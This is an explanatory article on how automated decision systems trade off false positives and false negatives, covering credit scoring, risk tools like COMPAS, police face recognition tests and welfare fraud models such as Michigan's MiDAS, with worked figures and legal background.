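Courts also have to weigh the two errors against each other, and the same formula can be reversed to find the weights a legal standard implies. A threshold of t implies that a false positive is t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad as a false negative. The two are equally bad under "more likely than not", which is a threshold of 50%. Federal judges on average put "clear and convincing evidence" at 75%, which implies that wrongly finding against someone is three times as bad as wrongly finding in their favour.

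The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. The lender's threshold is 9.1% because it weighs the errors the other way, treating a wrongful refusal as a tenth as bad as a default. The comparison is loose, because courts rarely put numbers on their standards, and Blackstone may have meant how many errors of each kind a legal system should tolerate, which also depends on how many guilty people come to trial.

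Some people object to comparing these costs at all because some harms have no common scale. We can measure a bank's lost profit in money, but not what a family loses when it loses its home, or what an innocent person loses by going to prison. The losses also fall on different people, and a gain to the bank's shareholders does not compensate a rejected applicant who would have repaid. On this view, a person may have a right to a certain standard of evidence whatever the totals are.

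The usual reply is that anyone who sets a threshold has already weighed the errors, even if they don't write the weights down. That is a good reason to work out the implied ratio and publish it, but it doesn't show that the ratio is fair or that a threshold has to come from adding up costs. A legislature could set the standard for imprisonment on principle and still find it useful to know how many errors of each kind will follow. The objection to adding up costs has much less force for small loans, where most of the losses are financial.

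### How lenders judge their models

Lenders often judge a scoring model by its AUC or by its Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one, so an AUC of 0.80 is a Gini coefficient of 0.60. Neither figure depends on the lender's threshold, so neither measures how many good applicants the lender refuses.

The default rate among approved borrowers depends on the threshold, but a lender can lower it by refusing more of the riskier applicants. Suppose that of 10,000 applicants, 6,000 have a 2% risk of default, 2,000 have an 8% risk and 2,000 have a 20% risk.

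| Policy | Default rate among approved | Good applicants refused | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the first two bands | 3.5% | 1,600 | 2,460,000 |
| Approve only the first band | 2.0% | 3,440 | 2,340,000 |

The stricter policy cuts the default rate by more than 40%, but it also more than doubles the number of good applicants refused, and the lender earns less.

A low score can cause the default it predicts. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, tested this with an American scoring rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. People whose inquiries fall just outside the window get a lower score than people just inside it, though their credit reports are otherwise alike. One extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. Among people with past blemishes on their record, it raised the default rate over two years by 3.2 percentage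 points, while people with clean records showed no effect.

For people with blemishes on their credit records, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling, meaning that the scores themselves affected whether people defaulted. Duarte and Fonseca show that a scoring company aiming for accurate forecasts would want to limit defaults caused by its scores, but one aiming to separate defaulters from others would not. AUC measures this separation, so a model's AUC can rise because its low scores caused people to default.

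### Refused applicants have no repayment record

To count wrongful refusals, a lender would have to know which refused applicants would have repaid, but it never finds out because they never got the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone records.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of those ended in default. The other 337,277 applications, 86% of the total, have no repayment outcome. LendingClub's decisions were 97.8% accurate if every refused applicant would have defaulted, and 11.4% accurate if every one would have repaid. Neither extreme is plausible, but the repayment records alone cannot narrow the range.

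Even the descriptions of the two groups don't match. *Hidden Tails* notes that the recorded amount for an issued loan can be lower than the applicant requested, because LendingClub's credit department may have reduced it, whereas the recorded amount for a refusal is the full request. The credit scores also come from different points in the process. A model may therefore pick up differences in record-keeping as well as differences between people.

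Developers normally train and test on the approved applicants, since only they have labels. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain that this overstates a model's performance because the approved applicants are those an earlier model rated safest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that such tests also misstate a model's fairness across all applicants.

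Scoring the refused applicants with the same model doesn't solve the problem. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a scorecard for small Malaysian businesses, built from the bank statements of approved firms. When its developers applied it to 264 refused firms, it rated 256 high risk and none low risk. These ratings match the earlier refusals, but they would match just as well if the lenders had been wrong about many of those firms, because none of the 264 had a chance to repay.

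### Ways to learn about refused applicants

Lenders' most common remedy is reject inference, which estimates what refused applicants would have done and adds the estimates to the data. In the simplest version, a model trained on approved applicants labels each refused one as a likely repayer or defaulter. Another version, called parcelling, groups refused applicants by score and assumes they would default at a higher rate than approved applicants with the same score, by a margin that someone has to choose. A third version gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones.

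The first and third versions assume that the recorded data explain who got a loan, so that refused applicants behave like approved ones with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption fails if staff overrule the score for reasons they don't record. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a lender that manually refuses people with a court judgment for debt when the model has no information about judgments. Ribeiro and Raimundo criticise traditional methods for this "blind extrapolation" in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025). They use a program that detects unusual cases to select more carefully which refused applicants to label. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Crook and Banasik found that the assumption held only under narrow conditions.

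More elaborate methods allow for hidden reasons, but they need a fact about each applicant that helps to predict repayment and did not influence the lender's decision. Bücker (2026) argues in *The price of a weak shadow variable* that a lender trying to predict default will already have used any such fact. The paper reanalyses data from a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The bank had scored applicants on 13 characteristics, and Bücker found none suitable for such a method. This negative result is more persuasive because Bücker was one of the researchers who originally applied such a method to these data.

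Bücker describes work from 2026 in which Bruno Scarone and Ricardo Baeza-Yates found that reject inference can also raise accuracy while recall collapses, if lenders repeatedly retrain their models on the inferred labels. The model then identifies far fewer of the people it is meant to flag.

A lender can instead approve a few applicants at random and see who repays. This needs the fewest assumptions, mainly that the choice is random and that later borrowers will behave like those in the trial. In the loan example, however, the lender loses 1,150 on average on an applicant with a 30% risk of default, so a trial with 1,000 such applicants would cost 1.15 million and leave about 300 people with debts they couldn't repay. If 20% of a random sample of 1,000 defaulted, the true rate would probably be within about 2.5 percentage points of that, but results for small groups would be much less certain.

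Kozodoi and colleagues had a rare sample of this kind from a company making small consumer loans. They found that reject inference could improve the scoring model only modestly, and that better evaluation helped more. Their method estimates a model's performance on approved and refused applicants together, using an assumed default rate for the refused. When they used it to decide what share of applicants to approve, profit rose by about 8%. The result depends on the assumed rate being roughly right, but a lender can at least state that rate openly and test others.

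The last approach compares lenient and strict lenders, much as researchers compare lenient and strict judges. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the timing of examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, an American law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, the default rate among the extra borrowers is 30%.

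Blattner and Nelson estimated that, among people who could refinance a mortgage only because banks had relaxed their standards, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted within two years. This shows that most refusals near a real threshold can fall on people who would have kept up their payments. It doesn't prove that the banks' usual standards were too strict, because a mortgage default can cost far more than the profit on a good loan.

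The estimate assumes that an examination affects defaults only by making the bank more lenient, and that an examination never leads a bank to refuse someone it would otherwise have approved. The first assumption is reasonable because examinations follow a fixed schedule. The method provides little information about applicants far below the threshold, because even a lenient bank refuses them.

### Noisier scores for people with thin credit files

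Blattner and Nelson also studied who suffers when credit scores are unreliable. They linked credit records for 50 million Americans to data on income, ethnicity and mortgages. For applicants refused a mortgage, they checked whether the person later defaulted on another debt, such as a car loan. This assumes that people who default on one kind of loan tend to default on another, which was largely true of approved borrowers. The method cannot cover people who can't get a loan of any kind.

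The credit score in the study, VantageScore 3.0, had an AUC of 0.805 for minority applicants and 0.863 for others. It was 0.787 for the poorest applicants and 0.868 for those with higher incomes. Differences in the credit files explained about half of the gap in predictive power. Many minority and low-income applicants have thin files, with few loans or only a few years of history, and a single missed payment in a thin file is hard to interpret. Training separate models for each group barely helped, even with modern machine learning, because it didn't add the information missing from the files.

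A noisy score especially hurts good applicants. Suppose people with thin credit files have an average default risk of 12%, and one of them has a true risk of 3%. A precise score would bring the lender's estimate close to 3%, but a noisy one might lower it only to 10%. That is still above the 9.1% threshold, so the lender refuses the loan. Without the loan, the applicant's file stays thin and the next score will be just as unreliable.

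Blattner and Nelson estimated that the random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. They then simulated a mortgage market in which scores were equally precise for both groups. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, which closed roughly half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half the increase came from fewer wrongful refusals. The approval rate for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also revealed more applicants to be bad risks.

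These results come from a model of competitive lenders, not from an actual change in credit files. Blattner and Nelson also define a wrongful refusal more narrowly, counting a refusal as an error only if the applicant's true risk was low enough to justify a loan, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. In the loan example, refusing the ten people in eleven who would repay at a true risk of exactly 9.1% is not an error in this sense, since even a lender that knew their risk perfectly would have no reason to prefer approving them. Refusing the person with a true risk of 3% is an error, and better data could help that person.

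### When the score is the decision

A credit agency often calculates the score while a bank formally decides on the loan, so it can be unclear who is responsible for a wrongful refusal. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant wanted to know how the agency had arrived at the score.

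The case depended on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the article applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It rejected a narrower reading, under which SCHUFA only prepares a number and the bank makes the decision, because that would leave a gap in legal protection. According to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases".

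Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never invokes it. The law allows exceptions, for instance where national legislation authorises such decisions with suitable safeguards. The law firm Michalsons reports that the Court sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided such an exception.

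The ruling's test is how much a score influences a bank's decision. Whether or not the score is accurate, it falls under Article 22 if banks nearly always follow it, and may not if they often don't. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", but the share of low-scoring applicants a bank still approves would be useful evidence of the score's influence.

The GDPR also entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that this means an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

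### Explaining a refusal in the United States

American law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. Under the official commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors the system scored and must not omit any principal reason. Otherwise it could cite a harmless factor when the real reason was, for example, the applicant's race. The commentary does not prescribe one method for choosing the reasons, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

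In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular on credit refusals by complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau said that lenders could not use the complexity or opacity of their technology as an excuse. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. It also withdrew a later circular on refusal notices, according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

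Lenders still have a duty to give reasons. NCLC (2025), an American consumer law centre, points out that the withdrawals changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation. The regulator has withdrawn its explicit statement about opaque models, but the rule it interpreted still contains no exception for such models.

A more substantial change came on 21 July 2026, when a rule removing the "effects test" from Regulation B took effect (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that looked neutral but disadvantaged a protected group, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* criticises the change. The test could have covered a score that is much noisier for minority applicants, so removing it weakens one incentive for lenders to measure that difference.

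Refusal notices list the factors that lowered an applicant's score, but they don't show how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid. A lender may truthfully cite "insufficient credit history" when refusing someone with only a 3% risk of default.

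## How an average hides differences between groups

Suppose a system correctly classifies 97% of people in a group that makes up 90% of the population, and 80% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 80% = 95.3%. Among 10,000 people, it makes 270 mistakes in the larger group and 200 in the smaller one, so 10% of the population bears 43% of the errors.

The smaller group has little effect on overall accuracy because the average weights each group by its size. If accuracy in that group fell from 80% to 70%, the overall figure would drop by only one point, to 94.3%. A developer who wants to raise the overall figure gains as much from a one-point improvement in the larger group as from a nine-point improvement in the smaller one.

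Publishing accuracy separately for each group helps, but two groups with equal accuracy can still face opposite kinds of error, as applicants did under the strict and lax lending models. So evaluators also compare false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV. If the property is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect system cannot equalise all three across the groups.

### The COMPAS dispute

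This problem became widely known in 2016, when ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to have a high risk rating from COMPAS. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high rating was about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, while Northpointe was comparing PPV. Pollanen's figures for the tool's violence flag show the kind of gap ProPublica objected to. Among defendants with no new arrest for violence, the tool flagged 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white ones.

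Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) how both sides could be right. With p as the base rate and FNR as the false negative rate, any system's false positive rate (FPR) is:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This follows from the definitions. People correctly flagged make up p × (1 − FNR) of everyone screened. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, the number of wrong flags for each correct one, gives the share wrongly flagged. Dividing by 1 − p expresses this as a share of the people who lack the property.

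Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 20% and 10%. In both, PPV is 60% and the system misses 40% of the people who have the property. In the first group, it correctly flags 120 of the 200 people with the property and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, or 10%. In the second, it correctly flags 60 of 100 and wrongly flags 40 of 900, or 4.4%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people without the property are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

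The developer can equalise the false positive rates only by making something else unequal. In each cell of the table, the group with the 20% base rate comes first.

| Measures kept equal | PPV | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and false negative rate | 60% and 60% | 40% and 40% | 10% and 4.4% |
| Both error rates | 60% and 40% | 40% and 40% | 10% and 10% |
| PPV and false positive rate | 60% and 60% | 73% and 40% | 4.4% and 4.4% |

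The second row achieves equality by wrongly flagging 50 more people in the second group, and the third by missing 67 more in the first.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, which applies before anyone sets a threshold. They considered scores that are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the property. In each group, x is the average score of people with the property and y is the average score of people without it. Calibrated scores average out to the base rate, p, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which gives y = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − x). Two groups can therefore have the same x and y only if their base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with x at 1 and y at 0.

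These results apply to human judges as much as to software, but they don't make every gap between groups unavoidable. When two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the ratio of their false positive rates equals the ratio of their base rate odds, which is 2.25 in the example. For the COMPAS violence flag, the ratio of false positive rates is 2.9. Base rates of 28% and 12%, for example, would produce that ratio under the same conditions. If the recorded base rates are closer together than that, they don't explain the gap on their own.

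A better tool also narrows the gap. With a PPV of 90% and a false negative rate of 10%, the false positive rates in the example would be 2.5% and 1.1%.

### The case for each criterion

The argument for equal PPV is that a flag should be equally likely to be correct whichever group the flagged person belongs to. Otherwise, a judge who knew the figures would have a reason to take a flag less seriously for one group than for another. But equal PPV does not limit how many innocent people the system flags in either group.

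Equal false positive rates protect those innocent people, which matters most when someone can lose their liberty because of a flag. But the rate also depends on who else is in the group. Suppose police arrested another 800 people from the first group for trivial offences, and the system, correctly, flagged none of them. The group's false positive rate would halve to 5%, though the 80 people wrongly flagged would be no better off. Equalising the rates may also require a different threshold for each group, so that two defendants with the same estimated risk are treated differently because of their race.

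Equal false negative rates matter when people benefit from being found, as in screening for a disease. They also matter when a missed offender's victims tend to come from the offender's own community.

Others would use one threshold for everyone and accept the resulting group rates. By the reasoning used to set a lender's threshold, this minimises total harm if each type of error is equally harmful in every group and the estimated probabilities are right for each group. But it ignores how the harm is distributed, and the estimates are often wrong for a group whose records are less informative.

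The case for equal false positive rates is strongest for detention, because wrongly detaining someone does them severe harm that no gain elsewhere makes up for.

### Heavier policing and the surveillance ceiling

The base rates in these calculations come from police records, and so do many of the facts that risk tools use. Pollanen shows how this can make a flag less reliable for people police watch closely. Many tools add up recorded risk markers, such as past arrests and pending charges, and flag anyone with enough of them. Heavier policing gives more markers to people who will never commit a violent offence, so the tools flag more of these people. This lowers the highest PPV a tool can achieve for their group, a limit Pollanen calls the surveillance ceiling.

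In Pollanen's example, a tool uses ten markers to flag people in two groups, and 3% of each group will be violent. Those people have the same pattern of markers in both groups, and the tool finds 62.4% of them. Among everyone else, each marker appears in 15% of people in the less policed group and 35% in the more policed group. The false positive rate is therefore 1.1% in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed group, and the PPV (the share of flagged people who will be violent) is 64% and 11%, respectively.

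These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that offenders have equally long records in both groups. If heavier policing also adds markers to offenders' records, the tool finds more of those offenders. In Pollanen's variant, this narrows the gap in PPV from about sixfold to fivefold. The 11% is the PPV at one threshold, and the group's PPV could be higher at another.

In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate was 2.9 times as high. This is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it, because Chouldechova's identity shows that different base rates could produce a similar pattern.

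Policing also affects the labels. Suppose 30% of flagged people in each group commit a violent offence, but police arrest 80% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The PPV calculated from arrests would be 24% and 15%, even though the flags were equally reliable. Unequal policing can therefore create a false difference in PPV, as it does here, or hide a real one.

### Error rates in police face recognition

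Tests of face recognition avoid much of this trouble with labels, because testers know who is in each photograph. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tests Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database for people in crime scene images. The laboratory used photographs of the recruits from its Corsight test and searched about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. The false positive rate here is the share of searches for someone not in the database that return a candidate above the threshold.

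| Threshold | People in the database found | False positive rate, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
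| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The 9.9% false positive rate for Black women comes from a threshold of 0.80, where the overall rate is 2.7%. At 0.90 there are no false positives, but the misses become uneven across groups. The software then finds 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of white people and 86.9% of Black people.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives one number, a success rate of over 99% for people in the database at the setting police use. It mentions higher error rates for some groups "in a limited set of circumstances" but gives no figures for them. In the laboratory's results, the success rate exceeds 99% only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At the police's setting, a tenth or more of searches for Black women who are not in the database may therefore produce a false candidate.

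Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024, then reversed the decision a month later. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, and forces complained of losing leads. In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of true matches. If the same was true of police images, most of the lost leads were false. But crime scene images are often much worse than the test photographs, so police may have lost many real leads too.

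A false match in these searches harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect and usually belongs to the same group as the person in the image. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. Black women account for about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.70, while white men account for 69% of arrests and would be 29% of the top false candidates. These shares are only a guide because the real database has a different mix of people from the test database.

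The Home Office says officers check every candidate before acting, and it has also bought replacement software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which that software made no errors for any group. Outside that range, groups differed. At a high threshold, the software found 95% of people overall and 95.3% of Black men, but 90.2% of Black women. The real database holds about 19 million photographs, roughly a hundred times as many as the test database, so any software has far more chances to make a false match.

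Differences between groups also depend on the settings in the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police uses for live facial recognition. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre in Cambridge, notes that the software's false positive rates did not differ significantly between groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that they did differ significantly at 0.58 and 0.56.

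### Results from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests many companies' algorithms on much larger collections of photographs. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searches with 858,098 images of men and women born in four regions. For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for eastern European women who were not in the database gave a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high. With another, the rate for West African women was 19 times as high. With a third, no group's rate was more than three times as high.

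Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as eastern European women and so offered more chances of a false match. Adjusting for that leaves a roughly 60-fold gap. The same adjustment widens the gap for West African women, because the database held relatively few of them.

In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk, Grother reports that false match rates still vary between groups for most algorithms in NIST's one-to-one tests, which compare pairs of photographs. Better cameras would not remove this variation. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting or a badly angled camera mainly causes misses, whereas false match rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs. One possible cause is that developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups.

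An operator usually has to use one threshold for everyone because the system can't adjust it to the person in the picture. NIST recommends setting the threshold by the group with the highest false positive rate. This protects that group from false matches but causes more misses for everyone.

### How finely to divide people

Broad groups can hide differences just as an overall average does. In the Cognitec test at 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Separating results by age as well can reveal more differences. In an example from NIST, an algorithm set to produce one false match in about 33,000 comparisons overall produced one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

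But smaller groups give less certain results. The Cognitec test included 60 Black women, and the National Physical Laboratory puts the standard error of the 9.9% at 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between about 5% and 15%. The women supplied nearly 600 searches, but photographs of the same person tend to cause the same mistakes, so the number of people matters more than the number of searches. If each search had been independent, the standard error would have been only 1.2 points.

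The difference between the rates for Black women and white women is far too large to be chance. It is much less certain that the rate for Black women is almost 100 times as high, because the standard error of the 0.1% rate for white women is as large as the rate itself.

A small test can also make a system look fairer than it is. The laboratory counts software as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, and a test with few people often misses a real difference. At 0.85, Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and white women had no false positives, but there were too few errors to establish a difference. Testing many groups creates the opposite risk, because at the usual 5% significance level, about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance even if no real differences exist.

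Measuring a false positive rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 independent people who lack the property. If an evaluator divides 2,000 such people evenly into 50 groups, each group has 40 people and the margin of error is nearly seven points. False negative rates are harder to measure because they depend only on people who have the property. At a 1% base rate, a group of 10,000 contains about 100 of them. It makes sense to choose the groups before the test, concentrate on combinations where earlier evidence suggests a problem, and recruit extra people from them.

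### When nobody has recorded the group

Many operators don't know the ethnicity of the people they screen. The National Physical Laboratory recruited people who stated their own. NIST had no ethnicity data, so it used country of birth instead, choosing countries with little recent migration between continents. That works for comparing algorithms, but it can't give an error rate for Black people born in Britain, for example.

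Location can also substitute for records of race. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how American regulators banned a retailer for five years from using face recognition in its shops, noting higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. Comparing stores can reveal a problem without recording customers' race, but it can't separate the effect of customers' faces from that of other factors, such as worse cameras in those stores.

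Substitutes also tend to make differences look smaller. Suppose the true false positive rates in two equally large groups are 10% and 2%, and the substitute puts a random fifth of each group in the other. The measured rates would be 8.4% and 3.6%, a gap of 4.8 percentage points instead of 8. An operator can estimate this effect by asking a sample of people which group they belong to and comparing their answers with the groups the substitute assigns them.

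## Welfare fraud and what the system is compared with

A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but a welfare agency can investigate a flagged claim, which makes it easier to measure how many flags are correct. Often, though, the investigation establishes something other than the fraud the tool was bought to detect. An agency may count a fraud flag as correct because the claim deserved a closer look or because the agency had overpaid, and both categories include honest mistakes. Researchers call such a substitute for the intended outcome a proxy label.

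The share of correct flags also means little unless it is compared with what the agency would find without the tool. Staff who pick claims by experience find some incorrect ones, and so do staff who pick them at random. If 10% of all claims contain an error, a model whose flags are right 12% of the time does only slightly better than random selection.

### Fraud and honest mistakes in Michigan

Fraud means deliberately deceiving an agency to get benefits, and claim records rarely show what someone intended. Consulting firms, which often sell the detection software, estimate that fraud accounts for nearly 5% of benefit spending, while some national auditors estimate 0.2% to 0.4%, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

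Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MiDAS that applied fixed rules automatically, did not learn from past cases, and did not distinguish fraud from mistakes. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, explains that MiDAS averaged a claimant's earnings over each quarter. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the next eight. MiDAS would spread the $6,500 over all 13 weeks, at $500 a week, so the claimant would seem to have lied eight times.

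MiDAS then posted questions to claimants' online accounts and gave them ten days to reply. Because it searched up to six years back, many of them had stopped claiming and no longer checked their accounts. If they didn't answer, the system issued a finding of fraud. The agency demanded the money back with penalties of 400%, and more than a thousand people declared bankruptcy.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency accused more than 40,000 people. The often-quoted figure that 93% of the accusations were wrong comes from a review of only some of them. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it when the state had re-examined part of the 53,633 flagged cases. According to a court ruling that Gilman quotes, over 22,000 were reviewed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)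 shows that the computer alone had decided the cases reviewed in 2016.

The state later reviewed all the unappealed cases. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the results.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
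| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. If so, MiDAS was much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. But three months earlier, the unemployment agency had reported that 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement came from averaged wages, and an average can't show that anyone was overpaid in a particular week.

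### Better than random selection

An agency can compare a model with random selection by dividing the share of the model's flags that are correct by the share of all claims that are incorrect. This ratio also equals the model's sensitivity divided by the share of claims it flags. In the running example, 15.4% of flags are correct and 1% of all claims are incorrect, so a flagged claim is 15.4 times as likely to be incorrect as a randomly chosen one, although most flags are wrong.

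The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publishes this ratio for a model that screens requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. An advance is a loan to cover bills until the first payment arrives. In 2024–25, the model was 2.9 times as good as random selection at finding fraudulent requests, according to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025).

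The comparison is well designed. Staff receive a mixture of high-risk and low-risk requests without knowing the scores, or even that a model referred the requests, so the scores can't affect their decisions. The department says it combines the two groups "in equal proportions". This can't mean half of each, because flags could then be correct at most twice as often as the mixture. Presumably staff check the same fraction of each group. A referral counts as "correct" if staff refuse the advance, which is weaker evidence of fraud than an investigation would provide.

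However, the ratio alone doesn't show how many flags are wrong, because that also depends on the base rate. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that fraud and error cost between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million it advanced, or up to 7.5%. At a base rate of 7.5%, about 22% of flags would be correct. This is a rough guide, because the estimate measures money rather than requests and covers advances already paid. The ratio also doesn't show how much fraud the model catches, because that depends on how many requests it flags. If it flagged 5% of requests, it would find 14.5% of the fraudulent ones, but the department withholds the scale of its use from the transparency record for the *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

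In the department's fairness tests, the model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and the older group's referrals were 42% less likely to be correct. Older claimants were therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly referred. People without UK nationality were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be referred, though their referrals were about as reliable. The department saw "minimal concerns" of unfair treatment but decided to retrain the model. When staff approved a flagged person's request, the typical delay was one day.

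The financial return is small. The model has saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts the return at no more than about £1.6 million a year and notes that nobody outside the department knows what the model cost. The department says its wider improvements to checks have indirectly prevented much more fraud. By comparison, the department's Targeted Case Review, a programme of checks on claims, saved an estimated £581 million in three years. In 2024–25 it found that 20% of the claims it reviewed were incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

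Experts who examined Rotterdam's welfare fraud model for Lighthouse Reports judged that it performed little better than random selection. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients each year and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores. The model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, used 315 facts and opinions about each person, including gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their self-esteem.

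A model that weak can be worse than random selection for the people it scores. If Rotterdam had picked 1,000 welfare recipients at random each year, each recipient could have expected one investigation in 30 years. A model tends to keep picking people with the same characteristics. One mother of two told the journalists that repeated investigations had harmed her health, although the city never found that she had done anything wrong.

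### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

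The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators, choose them more accurately and treat groups more fairly than caseworkers did. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Dutch officials also had to recover from a scandal in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

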